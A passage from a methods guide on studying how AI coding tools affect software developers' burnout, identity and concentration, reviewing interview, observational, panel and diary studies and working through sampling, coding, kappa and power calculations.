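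Measuring AI use, demands and burnout at different times would help to establish which came first. A researcher could record AI use in January, demands in March and burnout in May, and also measure demands and burnout in January to account for people's starting levels. Starting levels mattered a lot in Wang and Li's study, which surveyed 313 employees in various jobs twice, a month apart. Earlier burnout, motivation, age and income accounted for about 73.6% of the variation in later burnout, and adding earlier AI use raised this only to 74.5%. Burnout also predicted later AI use in their main analysis, although not reliably in a second one, so Feng and colleagues were right to worry that burnout might influence AI use.

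Wang and Li also examined the parts of burnout separately. Earlier AI use predicted a weaker sense of professional efficacy (0.303) and more cynicism (0.124), but its link with exhaustion (0.075) was not statistically significant. If AI mainly caused burnout by adding work, exhaustion should have risen first. A month may be too short for exhaustion to build up, or AI may make people feel less capable before it makes them tired.

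## Interviewing and observing developers

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions about answers that a written survey would only record. One respondent to Feng and colleagues' survey wrote of losing their passion for the work. An interviewer could have asked what they had been passionate about, when the passion began to fade and what else was going on at the time.

Interviews show how people make sense of a change, and they reveal causes that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. Suppose one in ten developers at a company has a particular problem with AI and would mention it in an interview. A researcher who interviews 21 developers at random has an 89% chance of hearing about the problem (1 − 0.9²¹). If it affects one in twenty, the chance is 66%.

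Interviews are a poor way to find out how common something is. If all ten developers in a study describe the same problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of their colleagues who have it runs from 69% to 100%. That range assumes the ten were chosen at random, but most interviewers talk to volunteers. They also ask each person slightly different questions, so a developer who never mentioned a problem may still have it.

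### Five costs at a Danish software company

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) studied a Danish company about a year after it began introducing AI. The company, called SoftHouse in the paper, has 1,200 employees and builds systems for public health, government and taxation, some of them more than 20 years old. SoftHouse started with GitHub Copilot in January 2025, dropped it after three months because engineers complained about the quality of its code, and switched to Claude Code, a coding agent, and Claude Desktop, a chat application.

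The researchers held five meetings with senior managers to learn how the company had gone about it. They then interviewed 21 people for about 50 minutes each: ten software engineers, three architects (who design the overall structure of systems), three testers and five managers. More than half had worked in software for at least 20 years, and only one was junior. Twelve of the 21 read a 15-page report of the findings and commented on it in a second interview.

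Alami and colleagues define psychological costs as "adverse cognitive, emotional, motivational, and social experiences" during the adoption of AI. They found five.

| Cost | What people described | Software engineers (of 10) | Everyone else (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability anxiety | Answering for output they could not fully understand or check | 10 | 3 |
| Disrupted craft identity | No longer doing the work that had made them feel like engineers | 10 | 1 |
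| Eroded meaning and satisfaction | Less pride, enjoyment and ownership | 10 | 2 |
| Heavier mental load and workload | Checking output closely, and feeling they should do more because they could | 7 | 1 |
| Distress from uncertainty | Being unable to tell which skills and routines would last | 10 | 6 |

One engineer had to make notifications work on two kinds of phone and had no idea how. He stopped dreading the next day because he knew Claude would propose a solution, but he then wondered whether he could vouch for the result. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he told the interviewer. This anxiety adds to the workload, because people responsible for code they did not write feel obliged to read it line by line. A colleague remarked that the work would go a lot faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code.

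Developers often described quite specific losses of identity and meaning. One engineer had been proud of knowing his keyboard shortcuts and navigating a large codebase quickly, but neither skill mattered much any more. Another said he used to be an engineer who wrote code and was now one who prompted an AI and read its output. Alami and colleagues use that remark to illustrate both disrupted identity and eroded meaning, so the two losses are hard to separate.

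People coped by controlling the tools, limiting their exposure to them or putting up with the loss. To stay in control, they reviewed the agent's plan before letting it start and tested the code before accepting it. Some removed sensitive data before using AI, or refused to connect it to systems it could change. One engineer coded by hand at the start of each day to keep his skills, and others tried a problem themselves before asking AI. People found it harder to protect their sense of identity, though some decided that their job had always been to deliver software and that code was only a means of doing so. The engineer who coded by hand every morning had no similar way to deal with the mental burden, and said he just kept going.

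### Company decisions that made matters worse

SoftHouse did not require staff to use AI, but it introduced a five-level "maturity model", from novice to agentic, and encouraged them to assess themselves and move up. Managers described this as progress. A test manager called the measuring "very offensive and uncomfortable" and linked it to news of layoffs elsewhere. Another employee could not remember a company briefing that was not about AI.

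After a year, SoftHouse still had no comprehensive AI policy, and some customers forbade cloud-based tools. One manager had heard people say that they did nothing with AI because they didn't know what the company allowed. SoftHouse is proud of trusting its employees, but without clear limits, each of them had to judge the legal risk alone.

The company planned to have projects experiment and share what they learned. Testers found that most of the shared lessons were about other people's jobs. An engineer who had tried something that might not have been allowed hesitated to tell anyone, so colleagues missed the lessons they needed most.

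Alami and colleagues recommend clearer rules, an end to tying AI targets to individuals, and time in the schedule for checking AI output, but they don't claim to have tested these remedies. They also state that their claim that company decisions "amplify" the costs describes participants' accounts, not a measured causal effect. A comparison with a similar company that had no maturity model would make that claim much stronger.

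### Looking for costs and finding them

A study of psychological costs is likely to find some, and this one's definition includes only bad experiences, so relief or delight can't be a finding in its own right. The published part of the interview guide begins with neutral questions about how people use AI and how they feel about the change. It then has questions about how they are coping and whether they have concerns, but no matching question about what has improved. Even the reports of coding by hand may have been prompted by a question about whether people do anything to maintain their skills.

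Alami and colleagues argue that the drawbacks they found do not amount to resistance to AI. They found drawbacks at every level of use, including among engineers who ran agents through long tasks, and those who used AI little usually did so because customers restricted it or they lacked suitable tasks. This is good evidence that the engineers do not simply dislike the technology. It doesn't show how the drawbacks compare with the benefits, because the researchers did not set out to collect both.

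Recruitment can also bias an interview study. At SoftHouse, the AI programme director sent the invitation through project managers, received the volunteers' replies, and was one of the 21 interviewees. Critics of the programme had to sign up with the person running it, which may have deterred the strongest critics.

The many veterans probably pushed the results in the other direction, as Alami and colleagues acknowledge. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they worked with AI, they talked to colleagues less, concentrated deeply less often and felt less in control of their code. These differences were larger for more experienced developers. SoftHouse's only junior is among the ten engineers in the table, so that person also described a loss of identity and meaning, but one person is very weak evidence about juniors in general.

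Alami and colleagues suggest that AI's negative effects grow with "agency displacement", the extent to which AI takes over the activities through which people exercise judgement, expertise and ownership. This would explain why engineers suffered more than architects, but the evidence includes only three architects and three testers. The paper also has some attribution errors, which could make its counts by role unreliable. For example, it attributes the same complaint about irrelevant lessons to a tester in one place and a manager in another.

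The second interviews are weaker support than they seem. Participants generally agreed with the 15-page report, and the researchers changed nothing. But people tend to be polite about careful work they have just read, and the nine who did not take part may have agreed less.

### Developers who describe gains

Other researchers have heard more about gains, partly because they interviewed different people. For *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 senior engineers from Western technology hubs in 2025 and described a change "from coder to conductor". The engineers spent less effort on implementation and more on strategy, and judged their productivity by the impact of their work rather than the amount. They had more autonomy but worried about losing their skills, which threatens what self-determination theory calls the need for competence.

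Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers after surveying 132. On average, survey respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, and that 44% was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Several interviewees had taken on work that used to frighten them. One had expected to feel scared or bored by now, but instead found that their enjoyment had always come from what the code made possible. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, spoke of the end of an era.

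About half of the interviewees said that they collaborated with colleagues as much as before. Others took most of their questions to Claude. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came by less often, but admitted that the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. A survey question about "collaboration" would probably have recorded this change as a loss, without capturing the benefit to the juniors.

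Anthropic interviewed its own employees about a product they build. Their answers were not anonymous, since the first item in the *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name. The company interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so those with strong opinions are probably overrepresented. Praise from this group is weak evidence, but complaints are stronger evidence because employees had some reason to keep them quiet.

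For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, researchers watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes and then interviewed each for half an hour. All 13 were positive about working with agents. In the accompanying survey, 99 developers rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at an average of 5.1 out of 6. The researchers recruited the 99 through AI-related projects on GitHub and acknowledge that this favoured enthusiasts. They found most of the 13 through personal networks, looking for people whose workplaces required AI tools, so enthusiasm alone is less likely to explain why those developers were positive.

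These contented developers controlled their agents closely. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change, and one disliked it when the agent kept making changes before he understood what it was doing. At Anthropic, people tended to delegate boring tasks and keep the exciting ones. Together with the accounts from SoftHouse, this suggests that developers enjoy agents when they can choose which tasks to delegate and still understand the results. This is a hypothesis for a survey or an experiment to test, and interviews are a good source of such hypotheses.

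The same person can also feel both ways. Alami and colleagues quote an architect who was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" but also called himself "just a prompt monkey". Sorting people into winners and losers would leave out part of what he said.

### Watching people work

Interviewees can't report what they don't notice, which is a reason to observe them as well. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. Ye was on site regularly, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews with staff in various functions, not only developers. Ye told Counts, of UC Berkeley's Haas business school, that they had started with no hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it. They found that AI made work more intense in three ways.

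Often without being asked, people expanded their work in three ways. They took on tasks that used to belong to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. They fitted work into spare moments, sending a prompt over lunch, before a meeting or in the evening. They also did several things at once, sometimes running a number of agents while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

Ye was most surprised that people gave two different accounts of the same job. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities. Looking back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Both accounts can be true, and which one a researcher heard would have depended on whether they asked about the last task or the last few months.

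Ye studied only one company, without a similar company that didn't use AI for comparison, and the research was still in progress. Records of developers' activity provide some support. According to Scientific American, the company Multitudes found that engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests and submitted 19.6% more work outside their normal hours. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increases, and an agent left running overnight might submit work while the developer sleeps.

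Observation can also catch things that questions would not have brought out. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a researcher praised a junior developer for finishing a task quickly, and the developer replied, without being asked who deserved the credit, that "Cursor did the work", meaning the AI coding tool.

### Whom to interview

Interviewers should choose participants for variety rather than representativeness. A study of 24 people at one company could reasonably include six heavy users of agents, six light users, four people who refuse the tools, four who have left, and four who mostly review code that others produce with AI. Each group should include both junior and senior developers. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) summarises a study of 11 engineers in which juniors and seniors felt that AI affected their competence, autonomy and relatedness differently.

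Developers who have left their jobs are the hardest to find and perhaps the most informative to interview. Bilić Arar (2026), in *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*, retells an account from the researcher Annie Vella of a company where several engineers resigned at the same time. Some hoped the role would go back to what it was, and others left the industry. Bilić Arar blames a loss of identity rather than workload, but also cites Feng and colleagues, who linked burnout to workload. Researchers could settle this by asking the people who resigned. A company can forward a letter to former staff without giving the researcher their addresses, and colleagues often know where they went.

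Refusers need an interviewer who doesn't assume they are afraid. Some at SoftHouse could hardly use AI because their customers would not allow it.

Researchers can change their interview plan during a study. For *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) went back to 12 of the 27 developers they had interviewed for an earlier study, choosing those who had talked about being absorbed in their work and keeping it going. They later held eight feedback interviews, partly to check whether their theory made sense for work with agents. Researchers call this approach theoretical sampling. It is a good way to develop an idea, but it makes counting responses even less meaningful, because the researchers chose people for what they were likely to say.

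### What to ask

The questions below should take about an hour. The first six don't mention AI, so if it comes up, the developer brought it up.

1. How did you come to do this kind of work?
2. Take me through your last working day, from start to finish.
3. Which part of that day would you have been sorry to miss, and which part would you happily have given away?
4. When were you last proud of something at work? What had you done?
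5. When did you last finish a day worn out? What had happened?
6. What has changed about your work in the past two years, if anything?
7. Could you show me the last thing you did with an AI tool, or tell me why you don't use one?
8. What has it made better, and what has it made worse?
9. If the tools disappeared on Monday, what would you miss, and what would you be glad to have back?
10. Who do you know who sees all this quite differently from you?

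Question 8 should begin with "worse" for half the interviewees, because people say more about whatever comes first. The interviewer can use question 10 to find both the next interviewee and an opposing view. For someone who has left, the interviewer should change question 2 to cover a typical day in their last month. The interviewer should also ask what would have made them stay before asking about AI.

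The most useful question for an interviewer to ask is usually "What happened then?" Questions such as "How did that threaten your identity?" lead participants toward an answer. The invitation can honestly describe a study of how software work is changing, and the consent form can mention AI as one of several topics.

### From raw text to a theme

To code a transcript, a researcher attaches a short label to each passage that bears on the research question. Suppose Ruth answers question 6 like this:

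"The tax changes used to take me most of March. Now the agent's done by the first Tuesday and I spend two weeks reading. If it's got Latvia wrong, somebody in Riga gets short pay. Then my manager says great job, and I think, well, I read it."

| Ruth's words | Code |
|---|---|
| "done by the first Tuesday" | Writing takes days instead of weeks |
| "I spend two weeks reading" | Checking uses up much of the time saved |
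| "somebody in Riga gets short pay" | Checks for the sake of the people paid |
| "well, I read it" | Can't accept praise for the result |

It is normal to give one short answer several codes. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) gave a single response three codes, for new capabilities, speed and confidence.

Next the researcher compares Ruth with other people. Two colleagues also brush off praise, which suggests the theme "answerable for work that doesn't feel like mine". But Marek, who works on the hotel booking system, takes full credit for what his agent wrote. The researcher rereads his transcript and notices that he designed the feature himself and told the agent how to build it, whereas Ruth's agent works straight from the published tax rules. The researcher revises the theme to "people own the result when they made the decisions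 in it". This explains Marek as well, and unlike a topic heading such as "accountability", it is a claim that further interviews could contradict.

A researcher looking for harms would file the code about Riga under accountability anxiety and miss part of its meaning. Ruth is anxious, but the people in Riga are also the reason she thinks the work is worth doing.

### Two ways to make coding trustworthy

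In one approach, two people code the same passages separately from a fixed list of codes and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who hardly ever use a code will agree on most passages by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two researchers look for "loss of craft" in 100 passages. Both mark 20 of them, neither marks 65, only the first researcher marks 5 and only the second marks 10, so they agree on 85%. The first marked 25% and the second 30%, so the agreement expected by chance is (0.25 × 0.30) + (0.75 × 0.70) = 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A high kappa means that the researchers apply the label in the same way, but the label could still be a poor one.

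Appiah used reflexive thematic analysis, as did Vella and Blincoe. This method treats a theme as an interpretation, so two careful researchers may notice different things in Ruth's answer without either being mistaken. Measuring their agreement with a kappa would therefore not show whether the analysis is good. Readers need an account of how the researcher reached the interpretation. Vella and Blincoe explain that one of them did all the coding and kept notes on how her expertise might be affecting it, while the other questioned the codes and themes throughout. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026) describes its researchers' machine-learning background and the resulting temptation to explain social problems technically.

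Many studies fall in between. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026), three researchers worked together to group the material and discussed their disagreements.

How to analyse interviews depends on the claim. A researcher explaining why praise makes Ruth uncomfortable can use reflexive analysis, but one reporting that ten out of ten engineers had lost meaning is counting, and should have a second person independently code at least some of the transcripts. In the SoftHouse study, the first author led the coding and the second reviewed it, so the counts by role are less reliable than they look.

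### When to stop

Researchers usually stop interviewing at saturation, when new interviews no longer add anything important. Alami and colleagues judged that most of their categories had settled by the twelfth interview, but that the one on psychological costs took until the eighteenth. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents*, the researchers thought they were close to saturation after 18 interviews and stopped after two more produced no major new findings.

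Two consecutive interviews without a new theme are weak evidence of saturation. If one person in five would raise a certain theme, the next two interviews have a 64% chance of missing it (0.8²). Saturation also applies only to the kind of people in the sample. A twentieth interview with a senior developer will rarely add a new theme, but the first interview with someone who resigned might. It is therefore better to judge saturation separately for each group and to use the last few interviews for the people most likely to disagree with the findings so far.

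### Confidentiality when the employer opens the door

An employer that gives researchers access to its staff can also find out who talked to them. At SoftHouse, only the programme director and the first author were supposed to know who took part, and the company saw results but no transcripts. Alami and colleagues removed product names and internal jargon from quotations. However, their published table lists each participant's job, gender, years at the company, total experience and AI tools, along with the participant numbers used to label the quotations. Colleagues could probably recognise several participants from their table rows alone.

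Participants would be harder to identify if the table describing them gave experience in broad bands and merged rare jobs, and if some quotations had no participant number. The researcher should invite people directly from a full staff list, so that no manager knows who replied, and should offer to talk outside working hours and off the company's systems. Before the first interview, the employer should agree in writing not to ask for names or recordings and not to veto the findings.

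Consent is also less free at work when the request comes through a manager, because refusing is awkward. The form should explain that people can skip questions or withdraw, the deadline for having their words removed, and how long the researcher will keep the recording. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior*, the retention limit is three years after publication. Observers also have to consider bystanders, since a developer who agrees to share a screen can't consent for a colleague whose message appears on it.

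Confidential interview material can easily leak during transcription. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used a private copy of a speech-recognition program for some interviews and a commercial service for others, then replaced names with pseudonyms and described employers only in general terms. It removed identifying details before giving any transcript to an AI model for qualitative coding. A researcher who used the host company's AI account to process transcripts might give the company's administrators access to them.

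### Interviews conducted by AI

AI can now conduct interviews too. HackerNoon reports that an Anthropic tool interviewed 1,250 professionals from the general workforce, creative fields and the sciences about AI at work. Using human interviewers for that many people would be expensive. An AI interviewer can also work in the evening, keep to the interview guide and ask follow-up questions. Some people may find it easier to admit to a machine that they feel like a fraud.

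The 1,250 interviewees were volunteers, so percentages based on their answers are not reliable estimates for a wider population. Developers who refuse to use AI will probably refuse to talk to an AI interviewer, so the method misses the people who matter most to a study of purpose. Developers who have spent all day prompting an agent may give poorer answers to another one. And when the interviewer is made by a company that sells AI, interviewees may speak more favorably about AI than they would to a university researcher.

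A researcher can check for some of these problems by randomly assigning 60 willing developers to a human or an AI interviewer, both using the same interview guide. The researcher should then remove anything from the transcripts that reveals the interviewer, and give them to a coder who doesn't know who had which. If the people who talked to the AI report fewer losses, or tell shorter stories about them, the difference is probably due to the interviewer. Refusers and people who have left should still have a human interviewer.

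## Following the same developers over time

An interviewer who asks what has changed in the past two years has to rely on the developer's memory. A panel study relies less on memory because researchers question the same people again. It can show that Ruth, the payroll developer, has become more tired since the spring.

### Two questionnaires, six months apart

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* reports on the most relevant panel of developers who use AI. Vella and Blincoe ran one questionnaire in October 2024 and another in April 2025. They recruited people through social media, online communities and nine organisations, and participants had to be using an AI assistant. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible participants, the second had 101, and 95 people answered both. About 85% were men, and 41% of the participants in the first questionnaire lived in New Zealand.

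Both times, 84% said AI had made them more productive. By April, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said they spent more. Participants also rated how AI affected three parts of their experience, from 1 (much worse) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much better). These are the averages for people who answered both times.

| Part of experience | October 2024 | April 2025 | Statistically significant change? |
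|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops (how quickly and effectively they get feedback on their work) | 3.73 | 3.95 | Yes |
| Mental load | 3.74 | 3.60 | No |
| Flow (concentration without interruptions) | 3.54 | 3.36 | No |

The share of developers who rated at least one of the three as worse rose from 14% to 27%. Vella and Blincoe call the combination of steady productivity ratings and "eroding" experience a "productivity-experience paradox".

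### Supervisory work as a finding

Vella and Blincoe asked participants how much time they spent on six tasks, again compared with working without AI, and 69% thought they spent less overall. Among people who answered both times, the average rating for creation (designing, writing and restructuring code) fell from 2.51 to 2.40, where 3 means about the same time. The rating for verification (reviewing, testing and debugging) rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the gap between the two ratings doubled, and that change was significant. Because 2.92 is below 3, participants on average still reported spending less time on verification than without AI, but the reduction was smaller than in October.

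Participants' written answers suggest that some of the saved time went to directing the tool with instructions and context, evaluating its output, and correcting the result or fitting it into existing code. One participant would "'coach' the AI" when its first attempt was poor. Another said their work had become "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". Vella and Blincoe propose calling these activities "supervisory engineering work". They argue that this work is broader than code review because developers direct the tool before there is anything to review and often judge suggestions while writing code.

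The questionnaire had no item on supervisory work, so the study can't show how many hours it takes. Some of the saved time may have gone into finishing more tasks. But studies using other methods have found that developers do supervisory work. An observational study cited in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* found that verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of programmers' session time. Li (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, found that developers with AI assistants put more of their attention into creating code and into evaluating and verifying the results. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* concluded that professional developers do not "vibe code" (trust an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully). Vella and Blincoe leave it to future research to find out whether developers find supervisory work satisfying.

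### What survives of the paradox

Participants' average ratings were still positive in April. All three parts scored above 3, so on average participants thought AI helped them concentrate and reduced their mental load. The falls in those two ratings could be due to chance, and the only significant change was an improvement.

All the ratings also come from perceived-change questions. In April, participants compared working with AI to working without it, not to how they had worked in October. A lower rating for flow could mean that their concentration had got worse, or that they had come to remember working without AI more fondly. The steady productivity ratings are just as ambiguous, because a developer who became much faster over the winter could answer "much better" both times.

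The rise from 14% to 27% is better evidence of a change. Among the 94 people with complete answers, the number rose from 13 to 25. The published percentages imply that the number who rated flow as worse rose from 7 to 19, so lower ratings of flow account for nearly all of the increase. Vella and Blincoe don't report a significance test, but by a standard test for paired answers, the rise is significant if nine or fewer of the original 13 had left the group by April, and narrowly misses significance if ten had.

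The average flow rating fell only slightly because 35% of developers lowered their rating while 27% raised it. The standard deviation grew from 0.84 to 1.01, so developers seem to have become more divided about whether AI helps them concentrate.

Vella and Blincoe also suggest that AI may be weakening the link between developers' experience of their work and their productivity. The correlation between flow and productivity ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.20, a drop that is probably not due to chance. They also found no correlation between changes in flow and changes in productivity, but this is weak evidence because 77% of participants gave the same productivity rating both times.

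Still, most people who kept using AI felt more productive at both times, while a growing minority found it harder to concentrate. Both can be true, because people can finish work faster without being absorbed in it. The paper also doesn't measure job satisfaction, burnout or meaningful work, so it can't show whether the loss of concentration made anyone unhappy.

A newer survey found less favourable results for concentration. For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, 48 people rated the statement "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed" between June and September 2026, once for working with AI and once for working without it. The average rating was 3.02 out of 5 with AI and 4.25 without it, and only four people gave AI the higher rating. The tools were newer than in the earlier survey, and losing track of time is a stricter test than working without interruptions.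 Asking for two ratings is also more informative than asking about change, because it shows how much deep focus each person reports without AI. However, people who now use AI every day have to rate work without it from memory.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

A one-time survey compares developers with one another, but a panel can also compare each developer with themselves over time. The two comparisons can give opposite results. In this invented example, four developers report their weekly hours with coding agents and rate their exhaustion from 0 to 10.

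| Developer | Hours in January | Exhaustion in January | Hours in July | Exhaustion in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Jonas | 14 | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Marek | 20 | 1 | 24 | 2 |

A survey in either month would show a perfect negative correlation between agent use and exhaustion. Yet all four developers became more exhausted as their use of agents rose. Perhaps Marek's employer has modern code and sensible deadlines, which make him keen on agents and well rested, while Ruth's payroll system is exhausting to work on whether or not she uses them.

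A statistical model can estimate the two relationships separately:

exhaustion = a + W × (current use − usual use) + B × (usual use)

Here, "usual use" is a person's average over all the questionnaires. W describes changes within a person, and B describes differences between people. In the table, W is +0.25 and B is −0.33 points per extra hour.

*Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion* (Savolainen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) used models of this kind on a panel that began with 2,109 Finnish workers in autumn 2024. Frequent AI use was not associated with exhaustion. The participants were employed adults in general, so the result may not apply to developers who supervise agents all day.

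Comparing people with themselves over time removes confounders that stay the same, such as personality, but not those that change. If all four developers had tighter deadlines in July, the deadlines could explain their exhaustion. Including developers whose use of agents stayed constant helps to check this. If their exhaustion rose just as much by July, the agents are probably not the cause.

### Diaries and experience sampling

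Even in a panel, a question about the last three months relies on memory. In a diary study, people answer a few questions every day, usually when they finish work. In experience sampling, they answer very short questions several times a day about what they are doing and feeling at that moment. Microsoft researchers have run a diary study inside a randomised trial.

*Associations Between Daily EMA of Emotional Exhaustion and Monthly Burnout Symptoms* is a good model, although it studied people returning to work rather than developers. Participants rated how emotionally exhausted they felt "at this moment" from 0 to 100, once a day, at a time they chose between 5 pm and 11 pm. They got a reminder if they hadn't answered within two hours, and they also completed a burnout questionnaire every month. *When happiness strengthens engagement and performance* used three short questionnaires a day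 for ten working days, and participants had two hours to answer each.

According to *Tight cultures as a double-edged sword for burnout*, a diary lets people report their demands and burnout close to when they experience them. Measuring the two at different times of day also reduces common-method bias. Comparing a person's bad days with their better ones largely removes the bias from a consistently pessimistic outlook.

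Diary studies lose participants quickly. *Empowerment approach or burden avoidance?* recruited 150 employees of Chinese finance and IT companies to answer two questionnaires a day for five days, and only 124 provided enough usable answers. The missing days are unlikely to be typical, because a developer whose system has just failed is likely to ignore a questionnaire. Experience sampling also interrupts people, which is a problem when the study is measuring concentration.

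To avoid interrupting 76 developers while they worked, Li asked them to label their intentions, actions and emotions afterwards while watching screen recordings. Those who had worked with AI reported steadier emotions than those who had worked without it. This doesn't necessarily mean they were happier, since a tool that spares developers the frustration of being stuck may also remove the satisfaction of solving the problem.

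A diary should record the task as well as the feeling. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026), a 13-month study of three teams at an IT consultancy, people were satisfied with AI overall, but less than a quarter of the ratings were positive for its help with some tasks in connecting older systems. Recording tasks would also give an accurate share of time spent on each one, for use in calculations like the one about Marek's enjoyment of his week.

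### Four days at SAP

Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, combined a diary with controlled sessions to study 22 developers at two SAP offices in California. On the first and last days, each developer worked through six short tasks, such as fixing a bug, writing tests and summarising an email. Half had no access to GitHub Copilot in the first session, and everyone had it in the second. The researchers recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse, and participants rated their workload after each task. Between sessions, the developers did their normal jobs and noted each task on paper, along with its mental load, how productive they felt and whether they had used AI. A wristband measured heart activity, sweating, skin temperature and movement throughout.

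In the controlled sessions, people reported a lower workload when they used either Copilot's suggestions or its chat window than when they used neither. Using both brought no benefit. In their ordinary development work, however, they reported a higher mental load with AI (4.72 out of 7) than without it (4.14).

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, a 2026 paper on the same study, attributes the higher load to switching between tools and checking their output. It treats harder tasks as a less likely explanation because participants said they used AI for routine work. But developers chose when to use AI, and could easily have saved it for the harder problems within their routine work. They did not rate task difficulty separately in the diary, so the study cannot rule this out.

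The 2026 paper also corrects an impression left by the first one. Over all 445 diary entries, people felt more productive when they used AI, but they mostly used it for development, which they rated as more productive than meetings or administration anyway. Among development tasks alone, the difference in perceived productivity with and without AI was small and not statistically significant.

Before the sessions began, all 22 participants agreed that AI helped with monotonous tasks, but ten disagreed that it made them feel more fulfilled. The researchers attribute this to AI partly automating the hands-on coding that developers enjoy and leaving them with more problem definition and checking. That is plausible, but the answers can't confirm it, because someone who finds the job as fulfilling as before should also disagree with the statement. Removing a dull task can make a day more pleasant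 without making the work more worthwhile, so developers could give both answers even if none of them found the work less fulfilling. A diary question about whether the day's work had felt worthwhile, answered on days with and without much AI use, would have tested the explanation directly.

The diary entries also show why one rating says little about a person. After the researchers accounted for the type of task, only about 18% of the remaining variation in mental load was between people, and 82% was between one person's entries. A single entry therefore has a reliability of about 0.18 as a measure of someone's usual load. Averaging 21 entries, roughly what each person provided, raises it to

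(21 × 0.18) / (1 + 20 × 0.18) = 0.82

Keeping a diary can change the behaviour it records. After keeping one, 16 of the 22 participants said they would use AI differently, and one had noticed how much mental load came from managing several windows and tools at once. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, so these were not quite ordinary working days.

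### How many developers a panel needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an average change of 0.2 standard deviations, measured against how much individual changes vary. The number of people who must answer both times is

((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)² = 196

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of a significant result if the change is real. If 60% of people stay, as in Vella and Blincoe's panel, the researcher has to recruit 196 / 0.60, or about 327 people.

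With 94 pairs, the smallest change a study can detect with the same power is 2.8 / √94, or about 0.29. If people's October and April answers correlated at 0.5, the falls in flow and mental load were each about 0.19. A panel of that size would miss a real change of 0.19 more than half the time. Vella and Blincoe did no power calculation in advance, and they rightly warn against treating their non-significant results as proof that nothing changed.

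Comparing changes in two groups takes many more people. To detect a difference of 0.2 between developers who start using agents and developers who do not, a researcher needs about 392 people in each group at the end of the study, which means recruiting roughly 1,300 in total.

Better measurement can save some of that expense. Random error affects both questionnaires, so a change is less reliable than either score. If a scale has a reliability of 0.80 each time, and the scores from the two times have a correlation of 0.60, the reliability of the change is

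(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

Detecting the same real change would take only 98 pairs instead of 196 if the answers had no random error. Averaging answers from several days at each stage removes some of that error, so the study needs fewer pairs.

### People who drop out

Dropout distorts a panel if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Vella and Blincoe compared the two groups on gender, experience, role, programming language, company size and country, and found no significant differences. They don't report the same comparison for attitudes to AI, which matter more here, but their published averages allow a rough check. Flow averaged 3.57 among everyone in October and 3.54 among those who stayed, so the people who left must have started at about 3.6 and were no unhappier with AI at that point.

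The 63 participants who dropped out may have become unhappier after the first questionnaire and ignored the second because they had come to dislike the tools it asked about. If half of them would have rated some part of their experience as worse in April, the share of all original participants reporting a decline would be about 36%, not 27%. The second questionnaire also ended immediately for four people who were not using AI. A study of wellbeing should keep such people, because those who have given up a tool can help explain what was wrong with it.

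### Shifting standards and changing tools

People's standards can change along with their work. A developer might rate her tiredness 3 out of 5 in both January and July, even though by July she falls asleep on the sofa most evenings, because she now thinks this is normal. Expectations cause a similar problem. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a state transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Copilot. The first survey asked what they expected and the second what they had experienced, with slightly different wording. A lower usefulness score in the second survey could therefore mean that Copilot fell short of their expectations, even if it was useful.

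Concrete questions, such as "On how many of your last five working days were you too tired to do something you had planned for the evening?", are less sensitive to changing standards. Researchers can also have participants rate the same short description of a fictional developer's day in each survey. If a participant calls that day exhausting in January and normal in July, their standard has changed.

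Logs can record changes in behaviour that developers may stop noticing as they get used to a tool. *Evolving with AI* analysed two years of logs from 800 devices. Among AI users, the monthly number of returns to the programming window from another program rose by about 6.4 each month, while among non-users it fell by about 7.6. In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, 53% said that their switching between tasks had not changed. Different people provided the logs and the survey answers, so the study doesn't show that anyone misjudged their own behaviour. A panel that collected both from the same people could show whether they did.

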